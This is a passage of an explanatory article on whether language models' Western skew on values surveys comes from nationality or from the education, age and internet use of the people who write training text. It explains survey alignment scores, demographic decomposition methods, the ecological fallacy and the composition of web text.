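# Education, age and internet use as confounders of Western skew in language models

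## The finding that language models answer like Western countries, and the rival explanation

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. Psychologists and computer scientists have given these models the questionnaires that survey organisations use to measure people's values, which ask, for example, how important God is in the respondent's life or whether divorce is ever justifiable. The models' answers usually show a Western skew, meaning that they are closer to the average answers of Western countries than to those of other countries. The founding result came from *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023), and studies of much newer models have found the same general pattern, with some odd exceptions.

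Language models might resemble Western nations, or they might resemble one kind of person, educated, young, urban and online, who lives in every country but is more common in Western ones. These possibilities are hard to distinguish using national averages alone, because each average mixes people of very different ages, schooling and habits.

### How a model takes a values survey

The usual point of comparison is the World Values Survey (WVS), an academic project that began in 1981 and has completed seven waves of interviews. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) reports that the seventh wave (2017–2022) covered 66 countries and regions, with more than 1,000 respondents in each. Atari and colleagues describe the national samples as representative of all adults in private households, and say most interviews took place face to face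 in people's homes. The national averages therefore include people who have never posted anything online, including some pensioners and farmhands.

The model in these comparisons is nearly always a tuned one. Developers first train a base model, which only continues text, and then train it further on instructions and human ratings to produce the tuned model that the public uses. Opinions can enter at either stage. Liu and colleagues describe the initial training as giving the model a statistical prior over human opinions, which the later training shifts toward the views of the people who supplied the ratings. They tested only tuned models, so one cannot tell from their results which stage produced a skew.

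For each question, a survey gives the share of a country's respondents who chose each option. To get comparable figures from a model, researchers can ask it the same question many times and tally the answers. They can also read off the probability that the model assigns to each option number as its next word, though Liu and colleagues warn that these probabilities are usually far more concentrated on a few answers than human opinion is. They instead asked the model for the percentages directly, so that it writes, for example, 31% for option 1 and 4% for option 2. The wording of such a request changes what the result means. They asked the model to go by its "understanding of how humans may respond", so its percentages are an estimate of how people in general would answer. The same model might answer differently if a researcher simply asked it the survey question.

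Once both sides have a distribution, the distance between them is a matter of arithmetic. Liu and colleagues use an alignment score, a number for how close two sets of survey answers are, which implies nothing about whether a model is safe or its values good. For a question with N ordered options, the score is

1 − W / (N − 1)

where W, the Wasserstein distance, is the least amount of shifting that turns one distribution into the other, counted as the share of answers moved times the number of steps. Suppose that a model gives 60%, 30%, 10% and 0% to the four options of a question, and that a country's respondents gave 80%, 20%, 0% and 0%. Moving 10% of the answers from option 3 to option 2, and then 20% from option 2 to option 1, makes the two match. W is therefore 0.3 and the score is 1 − 0.3/3, or 0.9. The average over all questions is the model's score with that country, and 1 would be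 a perfect match.

Other researchers use means to place models on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which charts the world's societies on two axes, from traditional to secular-rational values and from survival to self-expression values. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the ten WVS indicators behind the map, including happiness, trust in other people, national pride, the importance of God, and views on abortion and homosexuality. Every respondent gets a score on each axis, and a country's position is the weighted average of its respondents' scores. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) standardises a model's answers using the means and spreads of the pooled human sample, orients them all the same way and averages them with equal weights, as it does for people. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) instead derives the axes by principal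 components analysis, a technique that finds the few directions along which countries differ most. The map is easy to read, but it shows each country as a single point and so leaves out differences among its people.

### The founding result

*Which Humans?* grew out of cross-cultural psychology, where researchers had complained for years about relying on participants from WEIRD societies: Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic. WEIRD people are unusual by world standards. On average, they are more individualistic, more trusting of strangers and less deferential to authority. Atari and colleagues objected to claims that language models perform or reason like "humans", and asked which humans the models resembled.

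They put the WVS questions to one of OpenAI's GPT models and drew 1,000 answers to each, about the size of a national sample. After cleaning, they had 262 variables on which to compare it with 94,278 people in 65 nations. They then grouped GPT and the nations by similarity. GPT was closest to the United States and Uruguay, then to a cluster of Canada, Northern Ireland, New Zealand, Great Britain, Australia, Andorra, Germany and the Netherlands. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the farthest. But GPT's closeness to Western countries was only relative, since it was an outlier from every human population on two of the main dimensions of variation.

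Atari and colleagues calculated the paper's best-known correlation in two steps. They first correlated each nation's average human answers with GPT's answers across all the variables, which gave one similarity figure per nation. They then correlated these figures with each nation's cultural distance from the United States, a measure that Muthukrishna and colleagues had published in 2020 and that was available for 49 of the nations. The correlation was −0.70, meaning that people's answers tended to resemble GPT's less in countries that were culturally further from the United States. Cultural distance therefore accounts for about half of the variation in similarity between countries (0.70 squared is 0.49). A rank correlation gave −0.72, and the relationship also held in a model that allowed for neighbouring countries being alike.

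As a further check, similarity to GPT was compared with three other national measures. It correlated at 0.85 with the UN's Human Development Index, which combines income, life expectancy and schooling, at 0.85 with GDP per person, and at 0.69 with the share of the population using the internet. These results confirm that the skew is toward developed, rich and connected countries. But development and wealth track the similarity at least as well as cultural distance from America does, and schooling and internet access also differ between individuals. The cultural distance measure covered fewer nations, so the difference in strength between its correlation of 0.70 and the 0.85 for development and wealth should not carry much weight.

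In two smaller experiments, Atari and colleagues tested GPT on more than opinions. In the triad task, a person sees three words, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", and picks the two that belong together. Westerners tend to pair by category (hair and beard), while people elsewhere more often pair by relationship (hair and shampoo). GPT's choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. In the other, they asked GPT how an average person might complete the sentence "I am…", and it favoured personal traits over family and social roles, as WEIRD respondents do.

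The triad result bears on the rival explanation, although the test was not designed to address it. All but one of the human populations took the test on a public website, so nearly everyone in the comparison was an internet user. Countries still differed, and GPT's score still fell among those of northern Europeans. This is some evidence against the idea that internet use explains the whole pattern, although visitors to a psychology website may differ between countries in schooling and in other ways.

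### The picture in 2025 and 2026

The GPT model of 2023 is now a historical specimen. Liu and colleagues tested eight tuned models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and the Chinese models Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-R1, on 144 WVS questions. They had removed questions that presuppose a life lived somewhere, such as what happened to the respondent in the last twelve months. GPT-5 had the highest average score over all countries, 0.8621. For individual countries they report DeepSeek-R1 in most detail:

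| Country | DeepSeek-R1's alignment score |
|---|---|
| United States | 0.8972 |
| Chile | 0.8948 |
| Myanmar | 0.7881 |
| Egypt | 0.7855 |

If every question had four options, a gap of 0.11 between the United States and Egypt would mean that the model's answers were on average about 0.3 of a step from the American ones and 0.64 of a step from the Egyptian ones, about twice as far.

The full ranking is less Western than its extremes. Across the models, Liu and colleagues found high scores for the United States, Canada and Chile, but also for Slovakia, Thailand and Mongolia. They suggest that a model may have picked up indirect signals about Slovakia and Mongolia from regional media. Their second analysis, which compared each country with the average of all human answers, raises another possibility. Some countries may score well because their answers are close to that average, so any model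 that gives middling answers will fit them. DeepSeek-R1 fitted Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia worse than the human average did, but it fitted the United States about as well and some developed countries better. A skew toward rich countries therefore remains after the correction, but it is smaller and less consistent than in the raw ranking. Three of the eight models, including GPT-3.5, did not beat the human average for any country.

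A model's country of origin seems to make little difference to the skew. China was among the six countries with which DeepSeek-R1 agreed least, at 0.8174, and prompting in Chinese raised the score only to 0.8498. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) gave the WVS and a questionnaire on moral values to ten Chinese and ten American models and found, in the words of its subtitle, that "U.S. Values Persist in Chinese LLMs". The reason may be similar training text, which Liu and colleagues suggest as the cause of the likeness among their own models. That would fit either explanation of the skew, since it doesn't establish who wrote the text.

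Results on the cultural map broadly agree in placing models near Western countries. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier test in which five GPT models landed near English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, asked Google's Gemma-4-31B to answer as a "typical person", with no country named. Its answers fell in the Catholic European zone. Naming a country moved the answers only part of the way toward that country's position. The map shows only this model, and the paper was still under review for a workshop. However, the same study also found that twelve models from several families predicted British answers fairly well but did much worse for countries that contribute little training text.

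Abels and colleagues also found that the model's answers varied far less than people's. They sampled 2,000 simulated respondents for each prompt, and many of these fell on the same point. A country includes old people and unschooled people as well as graduates, so a model that resembled a country should show a similar spread. A tight cluster looks more like one type of person. This is weak evidence, though, because other research has found that language models tend to give the most common answer on any subject.

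### Two explanations of the same averages

The national explanation is that models have absorbed the outlook of particular societies because text from the United States and its cultural neighbours dominates the training data. People in those societies would then share enough of that outlook to resemble the model, whether or not they finished school. The demographic explanation is that the people who write text and rate answers are similar in education, age and internet use everywhere, and hold similar values across borders. The American average would then be closer to the model than the Egyptian average because such people make up more of the American population.

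Atari and colleagues drew on both ideas without separating them. They attribute the skew to training text from WEIRD populations, which is a claim about societies. But they also say that little text comes from elsewhere because people there are less likely to be literate or to use the internet, which is a claim about individuals. The label WEIRD mixes the two kinds of claim as well, since "industrialised" describes a country and "educated" describes a person. For example, a professor in Cairo has more education than most Americans.

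More surveys of national averages will not resolve this, because the countries culturally nearest to the United States also tend to be rich, well schooled and online. What could resolve it is a comparison of people whose country points one way and whose background points the other. Take a university-educated city dweller in Cairo and a rural American who left school early:

| Respondent | National explanation | Demographic explanation |
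|---|---|---|
| University-educated American in a city | close to the model | close to the model |
| University-educated Egyptian in Cairo | far | close |
| Rural American who left school early | close | far |
| Rural Egyptian who left school early | far | far |

Under both explanations, the model's answers should be closer to the American graduate's than to the rural Egyptian's, so comparing those two can't show which explanation is right. The predictions differ for the rural American and the Cairo graduate. If nationality drives the skew, the model's answers should be closer to the rural American's, by roughly the 0.11 that separates the two countries' averages for DeepSeek-R1. If education, age and internet use drive it, the model's answers should be closer to the Cairo graduate's, and if those factors explain the whole skew, they should be as close to the Cairo graduate's as to a Chicago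 graduate's.

Both explanations could be partly true, in which case the order of the middle two rows depends on which effect is larger. A useful test therefore has to measure how far the score moves when the country changes and the background stays the same, and how far it moves when the background changes within one country. Earlier subgroup comparisons mostly stayed inside the United States, as Liu and colleagues note, so they could measure only the effect of background. The WVS has respondents of both kinds, but a national sample of little more than 1,000 people may contain few young urban graduates, and a score based on a few dozen people is noisy.

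## How a country's mix of people can create an apparent national skew

A country's average answer to a survey question depends on what each group in the country thinks and how large each group is. Two countries can have different averages even if their graduates agree with each other and so do their less educated people. Similarly, a country with many old people has more deaths per thousand inhabitants than a young country with equally good hospitals. Demographers therefore adjust for age when they compare death rates, and the same method works for survey answers.

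### Splitting the gap between two countries

Suppose each person belongs to exactly one group, such as graduates or non-graduates. Let a be a group's share of country A's population and x the group's average answer there. Country A's average answer is then the sum of a × x over all the groups. For country B, let the share be b and the average answer y. The same formula works for finer groups, such as the twelve formed by combining two levels of education, three age bands and two levels of internet use.

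In 1955 Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist and demographer at the University of Chicago, published a way to split the difference between two such averages. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, restate it in modern notation. With the letters used here, it is

gap = Σ (a − b) × (x + y)/2 + Σ (x − y) × (a + b)/2

where Σ means that one adds up the results for all the groups. The first sum is the composition effect, the part of the gap that comes from the different sizes of the groups. The second sum is the within-group part, which comes from differences between the same group's answers in the two countries. Economists use a more general version based on regression, the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, mostly to study wage gaps. *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities* (2017) calls the second part the "structure effect", because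 it reflects how the link between a trait and an outcome varies from one population to another.

Take an invented example, in which the figures are the share of people who say that divorce can be justifiable:

| | Share educated | Educated people's average | Everyone else's average | Country's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 50% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.70 |
| Country B | 10% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.33 |

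The gap between the countries is 0.37. One way to estimate how much of it comes from education is to reweight B's sample to match A's mix, giving each educated person a weight of 5 and everyone else a little more than 0.5. B's average rises to 0.45 and the gap falls to 0.25, so the mix accounts for 0.12. Reweighting A to B's mix is equally valid, but it lowers A's average to 0.62 and the gap to 0.29, so the mix accounts for only 0.08. The results differ because education makes a difference of 0.3 in B and only 0.2 in A. Kitagawa's formula multiplies the average of these two differences, 0.25, by the 40-point difference in the share of educated people. This gives a composition effect of 0.10 and leaves 0.27 within groups. Reweighting both countries to the halfway mix, 30% educated, also leaves 0.27.

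Kitagawa also had a three-part version, which, according to Oaxaca and Sierminska, adds a term for the interaction between the two kinds of difference. With B as the baseline, the three parts are 0.12 for the mix, 0.29 for the differences within groups and −0.04 for the interaction. The interaction is negative because A has a larger share of educated people, and the two countries differ less among educated people.

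The choice of direction can matter much more than this. Suppose education had the opposite effect in B, so its educated people averaged 0.3 and everyone else 0.4. The gap would be 0.31. Giving B more educated people would widen it to 0.35, while giving A fewer would narrow it to 0.23. Kitagawa's formula would give a composition effect of 0.02, making education look almost irrelevant. Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, found reversals like this in hospital data. Among intensive care patients with a moderately raised heart rate, the death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher for men than for women. With women as the reference group, the patients' condition on admission added 2.1 points to the gap. With men as the reference group, it reduced the gap by 0.7 points, although this figure was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

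Quintero and colleagues repeated the analysis on 139 subsets of the patients. A linear model produced at least one change of sign in 27 subsets, though only 2 were significant at the 5% level. A large pretrained model produced at least one in 76, with 19 significant. Better prediction therefore does not prevent these changes of sign, and they advise researchers to report both directions. This matters for Western skew because education may well weaken traditional values in some countries and not in others.

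### What a model looks like beside these countries

If a language model answers 0.8 in the original example, it is 0.10 from A's average and 0.47 from B's, so a study of national averages would report a clear skew toward A. But the model is 0.2 from both B's educated people and A's less educated people, so it would be equally close to the Cairo graduate and the rural American. Education and country both matter in this example, but the national averages alone don't show the effect of education.

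The gap between two countries can also come entirely from composition or entirely from nationality. If educated people average 0.8 and everyone else 0.3 in both countries, A's average is 0.55 and B's is 0.35. The model still looks closer to A, but the whole gap of 0.20 is a composition effect, because no one's answer depends on nationality. If instead people in A average 0.70 and people in B average 0.33 at every level of education, the gap is entirely national. A still has five times as many educated people, but reweighting by education doesn't change the gap.

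A country's mix of people can even reverse the apparent skew. Suppose 90% of A's people are educated, with averages of 0.7 for the educated and 0.3 for the rest, while 10% of B's are educated, with averages of 0.8 and 0.4. The national averages are then 0.66 for A and 0.44 for B, so the model at 0.8 looks closer to A, even though it is closer to B within each education group. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

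If researchers score each respondent's alignment with the model and then average the scores, the country's score is the average of its groups' scores weighted by group size, just as its average answer is the weighted average of theirs. Liu and colleagues instead compared the model's distribution of answers with the whole country's. Under that method, a divided country can score higher than any group in it, and can closely match a model with middling answers even if nobody in the country resembles the model. Suppose that a model says yes half the time, that 70% of a country's graduates and 30% of its non-graduates say yes, and that the two groups are equally large. Half the country says yes, so the country scores a perfect 1, although each group scores only 0.8.

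Under this method, there is still a limit to how large a gap composition can produce. If educated people answered alike in every country, and so did everyone else, the gap between two countries' scores could be no larger than the difference in their shares of educated people multiplied by the distance between the two groups' answers. DeepSeek-R1's scores for the United States and Egypt differed by 0.11. If the kind of person who resembles the model were 40 percentage points more common in the United States, those people's answers would have to differ from everyone else's by at least 0.28 to produce the whole gap. That is more than four-fifths of a step on a question with four options, and two and a half times the gap between the countries. This is possible, but a purely demographic explanation requires differences within countries that are much larger than the differences between them.

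### Confounder, mediator and selection

Researchers often call education, age and internet use confounders of the comparison between countries. Strictly, a confounder influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. Education is seldom a confounder of nationality and values in this sense, because it rarely determines which country a person lives in, except among emigrants. It does confound the looser inference that a model close to a country's average has that country's outlook. A difference in the mix of people between countries is enough to make that inference unreliable. Someone who only wants to know which people a model resembles doesn't need to ask why one country has more graduates than another.

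If the question is how living in a country affects people's answers, however, schooling may be a mediator, a step between the cause and its effect. A's government may have built universities and made secondary school compulsory, and this may have changed its citizens' views on divorce. The 0.10 that Kitagawa's formula assigns to composition would then also be an effect of living in A, and adjusting for education would remove part of the national effect. Internet use raises the same problem, because governments influence who can get online and what they can read there. Age is a weaker case, because institutions can change a country's age mix by affecting birth and death rates, but they can't change a person's age.

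Opacic, in *Disparity Analysis*, similarly distinguishes a descriptive approach, which splits a gap into parts, from a prescriptive approach, which estimates how the gap would change if someone intervened on one of its causes. The same numbers cannot automatically be used for both. *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities* treats a causal reading of the Oaxaca–Blinder method as valid only under further conditions. For example, devout parents might keep their children out of university and also pass on their views about divorce. Sending those children to university would then change their answers by less than the difference between graduates and others suggests. *A Causal Framework for Cross-Cultural Generalizability* proposes that researchers draw such causal assumptions as a diagram and use it to work out which comparisons between populations are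 informative.

Selection is a separate problem because it concerns whose words reach the model. Suppose only educated people write text, and A and B supply equal amounts of it. A model that reproduces the average view in that text will answer 0.70, halfway between the two educated groups' averages of 0.8 and 0.6. This equals A's national average and is 0.37 from B's, so a survey comparison would show a perfect match with A even though half of the training text came from B. It would be wrong to conclude that the model had absorbed A's culture. It would also be wrong to call it a model of educated people in particular, because its answer is as close to the average for A's less educated people as it is to the average for educated people in either country (0.1 in each case).

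Reweighting a survey does not correct this kind of selection. It changes how much each group of respondents counts, but assumes that those respondents represent the rest of their group. Graduates who write online may have different opinions from graduates who don't, and a survey that records only education cannot distinguish between them. *Methods in causal inference part 3: measurement error and external validity threats* treats restricting the population studied as a bias in comparative cultural research, distinct from confounding.

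People are also selected into education, which survey labels don't show. B's educated people are the top tenth of the country by schooling, while A's are the top half. If B's universities admit mainly the children of a cosmopolitan elite, B's graduates may have had unusual views before they enrolled. Counting each of them five times would then represent a B with an elite five times as large, rather than a B that had sent half its people to university. Yu and Elwert (2025), in *Nonparametric Causal Decomposition of Group Disparities*, separate three ways two populations can differ: in how many people receive a treatment such as higher education, in its average effect, and in how far it goes to the people it affects most. Kitagawa's formula can't isolate the third.

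### Why national figures cannot settle it

Atari and colleagues found a correlation of 0.69 between a country's internet use and its similarity to GPT. This pattern among countries does not show that individual internet users resemble GPT. Inferring something about individuals from a pattern among groups is called the ecological fallacy.

*Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (Robinson, 1950) gives the classic demonstration, using the 1930 United States census. About 10% of foreign-born people aged ten and over were illiterate, compared with about 3% of the native-born, and the correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy was 0.118 for individuals. Across the 48 states, however, the correlation between the percentage of immigrants and the percentage of illiterates was −0.526. States with more immigrants had less illiteracy because immigrants had tended to settle where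 most native-born people could read. State totals of immigrants and of illiterates don't show how many people were both, which the individual correlation depends on.

Larger units made the distortion worse. Robinson found a correlation between being Black and being illiterate of 0.203 for individuals, 0.773 across states and 0.946 across the Census Bureau's nine groups of states. The high correlations in *Which Humans?*, including the 0.85 for wealth and for human development, are also between averages of very large groups, so their size does not show how strongly a person's income or schooling predicts their likeness to a model.

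The group correlation for internet use could in principle mislead about individuals, as the one for immigration did in Robinson's data. Internet users in every country might answer more like GPT than their compatriots do, which would support the demographic explanation. But the correlation of 0.69 would also appear if users and non-users gave the same answers within each country, and richer countries had both more internet users and more GPT-like views. Robinson concluded that researchers should never use group correlations in place of individual ones. That is fair when the question is about individuals, as it was in the studies he criticised. But part of the question about Western skew is about countries, so answering it requires data on individuals in many countries.

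Those countries must also overlap, which means each must have enough people of every kind for a comparison. If B had no educated people at all, Kitagawa's formula would have no average to use for them. Even in the original example, a sample of 1,000 people from B would include only 100 educated people, and after reweighting to A's mix, half of B's average would depend on those 100. By the usual formula for unequal weights, the result would be only as precise as one from an ordinary sample of about 360 people. Adding age and internet use makes the problem worse, because some combinations, such as elderly graduates who never go online, may hardly exist in a given country.

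Even samples from rich countries can have too few people in some groups. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* divided WVS respondents from China, Slovakia and the United States by sex, four age bands and three levels of education, which makes 24 combinations per country. The researchers had to exclude some combinations, most of all in the United States, where the sample had too few people of certain ages and education levels. They also left out social class to keep the remaining groups large enough. If researchers drop people in rare groups, their results describe only part of the country's adult population. Capping those people's weights keeps them in, but leaves some of the difference in mix uncorrected.

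### Three tests

Researchers can test the rival explanations in three ways if they have individual answers from many countries and reasonable overlap. The table gives the results for the two pure cases and the mixed example.

| | All composition | Mixed example | All national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between educated and less educated people in A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| The same difference in B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
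| Difference between A's and B's educated people | 0 | 0.2 | 0.37 |
| Difference between A's and B's less educated people | 0 | 0.3 | 0.37 |
| Gap between the countries, unadjusted | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Gap after reweighting both to 30% educated | 0 | 0.27 | 0.37 |

One test of the demographic explanation is whether, within each country, the model is closer to educated people than to less educated people, to the young than to the old, and to heavy internet users than to light users. The explanation requires such differences, in the same direction, in most countries. If the model is equally close to graduates and non-graduates, even large differences between countries in the number of graduates cannot produce a skew. Because young people in many countries have more schooling than their grandparents, a fair test compares graduates with non-graduates of the same age.

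Finding that a trait such as education predicts likeness to a model is much less decisive than finding that it doesn't. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* (1993) uses poverty to explain why. A person's race may strongly predict whether they are poor, but if the population's racial mix is nearly the same in two years, it can't explain why the poverty rate changed between them. Similarly, education could predict likeness to a model in both France and Germany but explain none of the difference between the French and German averages, if the two populations are similarly educated.

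Another test compares the same group across countries, such as graduates in Cairo and Chicago. If the model is equally close to each group wherever its members live, there is no national effect to explain. Researchers should compare the groups' answers as well as their scores, because a model that answers 0.5 is equally far from groups at 0.3 and 0.7, even though those groups disagree. Unequal distances would mean that something connected with the country matters beyond the traits used to form the groups. National culture is the obvious candidate, but religion and income also differ between people with the same schooling, and graduates may be a small elite in one country and half the population in another. A smaller gap between countries among graduates than among others, as in the mixed example, would suggest that educated people share some of their outlook across borders even though nationality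 still matters.

The composition effect can be measured directly by reweighting every country to the same mix of education, age and internet use and seeing how far the gaps between countries shrink. In the mixed example, the gap falls from 0.37 to 0.27, so composition accounts for a little over a quarter of it. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) applied this reasoning to European data and found that most of the gaps remained.

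If the gaps vanish, the difference in mix accounts for the skew, though a country's institutions may still have produced that mix. If they remain, differences in the mix of measured traits do not explain them, even if every country shows a steep gradient. Besides any effect of culture, the remainder includes the effects of traits that the survey missed or recorded too coarsely. Adding more traits won't necessarily reduce it. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2023), in an earlier version of their paper, quote Kitagawa's warning that a difference between two rates is unlike the variance in a regression, where adding variables explains more and more of the variance. A newly added trait can widen the gap as easily as narrow it, for example if people in the less Western country are younger and the model is closer to young people.

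## Who writes the training text, and what national internet figures explain

The demographic explanation assumes that, in every country, the people who write a model's training text are younger, more urban and better educated than the rest of the population. There are good figures on who uses the internet, weaker ones on who writes online, and hardly any on who wrote the text in a particular training set.

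### Who is online and who writes

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, publishes yearly estimates of internet use. ITU (2026) puts the number of users at 6.3 billion, or 76% of the world's population, but the share varies from group to group:

| Group | Share using the internet |
|---|---|
| People aged 15 to 24 | 86% |
| Everyone else | 74% |
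| Urban residents | 82% |
| Rural residents | 63% |
| High-income countries | 93% |
| Low-income countries | 32% |

Internet users are younger and more urban than people who are offline. But these differences are small compared with the gap between rich and poor countries. The share of people online is almost three times as high in rich countries as in poor ones.

The age gap is also much wider in poor countries. In *Internet use remains highest among youth, yet the generational gap is shrinking* (2025), ITU estimated that people aged 15 to 24 in low-income countries were 1.9 times as likely to be online as everyone else. In high-income countries they were only 5% more likely. So most pensioners and early school leavers in a rich country are online, while in a poor country only a minority of people are, and they skew strongly toward the young.

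The gap in internet use between rich and poor countries could produce a Western skew by itself. If internet users and non-users in the same country hold different views, a survey of users alone would come close to the national average in a rich country, where nearly everyone is online, but could miss it widely in a poor one. Training text written by internet users has the same defect, so it would represent the populations of rich countries better even if every country supplied its fair share. Internet-use figures for 2026 probably understate the problem, because training text has accumulated over decades in which fewer people were online.

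ITU (2025) found that education was the strongest predictor of internet users' digital skills, and that the most and least educated users differed substantially in digital content creation. The comparison by education covered only 19 countries. Rural users also lagged behind urban ones in content creation, although nearly everyone in both groups could communicate online. ITU infers skills from what people have recently done rather than from self-ratings, and only 48 countries have supplied comparable data on skill levels since 2020 (*Internet users' digital skills uneven*, 2025).

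Content creation skills are much less common than internet use. In the countries that reported data for *Lack of data for this critical enabler hampers progress assessment* (2023), an earlier ITU analysis, the median share of people using the internet was 87%, compared with 51% for communication skills and 25% for content creation skills. These figures don't measure how many people write for the web, because a person can have the skill without publishing anything.

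Surveys of particular websites come closer to showing who writes the training text. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2016 survey in which 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. OpenAI built the training set for GPT-2, an early language model, from pages that Reddit users had linked to. The paper also cites surveys in which women and girls were 8.8% to 15% of Wikipedia editors. These figures are old and cover age and sex, not schooling. The Reddit survey also counted people who only read the site.

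### How filters favour some authors

Developers rarely train a model on everything they collect from the web. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to tell Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit apart from ordinary web pages, then preferred pages that resembled the first group. A filter like this can favour some authors even though it has no information about them.

Gururangan and colleagues (2022) tested a reconstruction of that filter on articles from American high school newspapers in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*. Articles from larger schools, and from schools in wealthier, better educated and more urban areas, were more likely to pass as high quality. This is direct evidence of demographic selection within one country, which the demographic explanation requires. But the writers were all pupils of similar age and schooling, so the result concerns the places where they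 lived and not their own education. It also concerns how they wrote, and a filter that favours writing from these areas will shift a model's values only if people there also hold different values.

Filters can also favour some countries. *AboutMe* (Lucy and colleagues, 2024) collected 10.3 million web pages on which website creators describe themselves, and examined how ten common filters treated them. Some quality filters worked much like topic filters. Filters meant to keep English text missed some English writing from certain parts of the world, so an educated Nigerian's website could be left out of a training set because it is written in Nigerian English.

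### Rich countries also supply more text

The demographic explanation would be easier to test if every country supplied text in proportion to its population. The actual imbalance is enormous. In *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024), Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues set each language's share of the world's websites beside its share of native speakers:

| Language | Share of websites | Native speakers as share of world population |
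|---|---|---|
| English | 49.7% | 4.69% |
| German | 5.4% | 1.17% |
| Japanese | 4.5% | 1.47% |
| Mandarin | 1.2% | 11.62% |
| Hindi | 0.04% | 4.32% |
| Burmese | 0.0025% | 0.41% |
| Hausa | 0.0001% | 0.67% |

German has about 500 times as many websites per native speaker as Hindi. Internet access differs far less than that, so the imbalance must come mostly from what people do online and which language they use. The count is imperfect because it gives equal weight to every website, however much text it holds, and doesn't account for people who write in a second language. Many educated Indians write in English and their pages add to the English total, so the fact that half of the web is in English does not mean that Americans and Britons wrote half of it.

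Both kinds of selection can affect the same model. In the invented example where only educated people wrote text, a model trained on equal amounts from countries A and B answered 0.70. If A supplied nine-tenths of the text, the model would answer 0.78, close to the 0.8 of A's educated people. Both explanations would then be partly right, because the model's answers would reflect who writes in each country and how much each country writes.

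Researchers could separate these effects if they knew who wrote the training text, but they seldom do. Qi, Papyshev and colleagues (2025) note in *Whose Values Prevail?* that many developers don't publish their training data, and that even when they do, demographic information about the writers is often unavailable. It is plausible that young, urban and educated people wrote a disproportionate share of the text, and the evidence on skills and filters suggests they did, but nobody has measured how large that share is in a major model's training set.

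### A test with national figures

Qi and colleagues tried to find out which WEIRD traits are associated with giving answers similar to a model's. They compared answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Instruct with those from 64 countries and territories on the 47 questions about social values, attitudes and stereotypes in the seventh wave of the WVS. The prompt told the model to act as an average person living in a certain country. The default version didn't name the country, and the other version named one of the 64.

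They took the model's answers from the probabilities it assigned to the options. They measured closeness with the same scaled Wasserstein distance that Liu and colleagues use but did not subtract it from 1, so a smaller number means a closer match.

Each letter of WEIRD got its own national measure. Considered singly, all five went with closer answers under the default prompt. Since the five are correlated with one another, Qi and colleagues then put them into a single regression, which estimates how each one relates to distance when the others stay the same. It combined the answers from both kinds of prompt:

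| Letter | National measure | Coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western | Samuel Huntington's list of civilisations, yes or no | −0.32 | .047 |
| Educated | Mean years of schooling | −0.12 | .355 |
| Industrialized | UN index of industrial performance | 0.01 | .908 |
| Rich | National income per person | −0.47 | .004 |
| Democratic | Freedom House rating of political rights | −0.13 | .185 |

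A negative coefficient means that countries with more of the trait were closer to the model. A country whose income was one standard deviation higher was 0.47 standard deviations closer, other things being equal. The p-value is the probability of getting a coefficient at least this far from zero if there were no real relationship. Only wealth and being Western have p-values below the usual threshold of .05.

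Qi and colleagues conclude that wealth was the strongest predictor, ahead of whether a country is Western. That ranking depends on the units. They coded Western countries as 1 and the rest as −1, a difference of two units. If the coefficient keeps that scale, a Western country was 0.64 standard deviations closer than a non-Western one with the same wealth, schooling, industry and political rights. This is more than the effect of one standard deviation of income. Their evidence that wealth matters is good, but it doesn't show that wealth matters more than being Western.

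The result for schooling fits the demographic explanation poorly. If educated people everywhere resembled the model, countries with more of them should be closer to it, even at the same level of wealth. However, the schooling coefficient is not statistically significant, which doesn't mean it is zero. Its 95% confidence interval, calculated from the p-value, runs from roughly −0.38 to 0.14, which includes a moderately large effect and overlaps with the interval for wealth.

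Correlation among the measures adds to this uncertainty. Rich countries usually have long schooling too, so the regression can separate the two effects only by using countries where income and schooling diverge. The former Soviet republics of Central Asia, for example, combine long schooling with low incomes. Atari and colleagues found that Kyrgyzstan was among the nations farthest from GPT, which suggests that long schooling alone does not bring a country close to GPT. But Central Asian countries also share a history and a religion, and either could explain the distance. Qi and colleagues found that overlap among predictors inflated the variance of each estimate by a factor below 3. This is tolerable by common standards, but it can still make the margins of error up to 1.7 times as wide as with unrelated predictors.

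Regression also attributes an effect to whichever measure best tracks the real cause. Suppose the real cause is the share of people who went to university. Mean years of schooling is a crude measure of that share, since a country where everyone has eight years of school has the same mean as one where half the people have sixteen and half have none. If national income tracks university attendance more closely, the regression will attribute the effect to income. And because all of these figures describe countries, using them to infer which individuals resemble the model would be an ecological fallacy.

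### Internet use and internet freedom

Qi and colleagues also asked why rich and Western countries were closer. They hypothesized that these countries dominate the training text, and tried three proxies for dominance: the number of internet users in a country, the share of its people who are online, and its Freedom House internet freedom score, which covers obstacles to access, limits on content and violations of users' rights.

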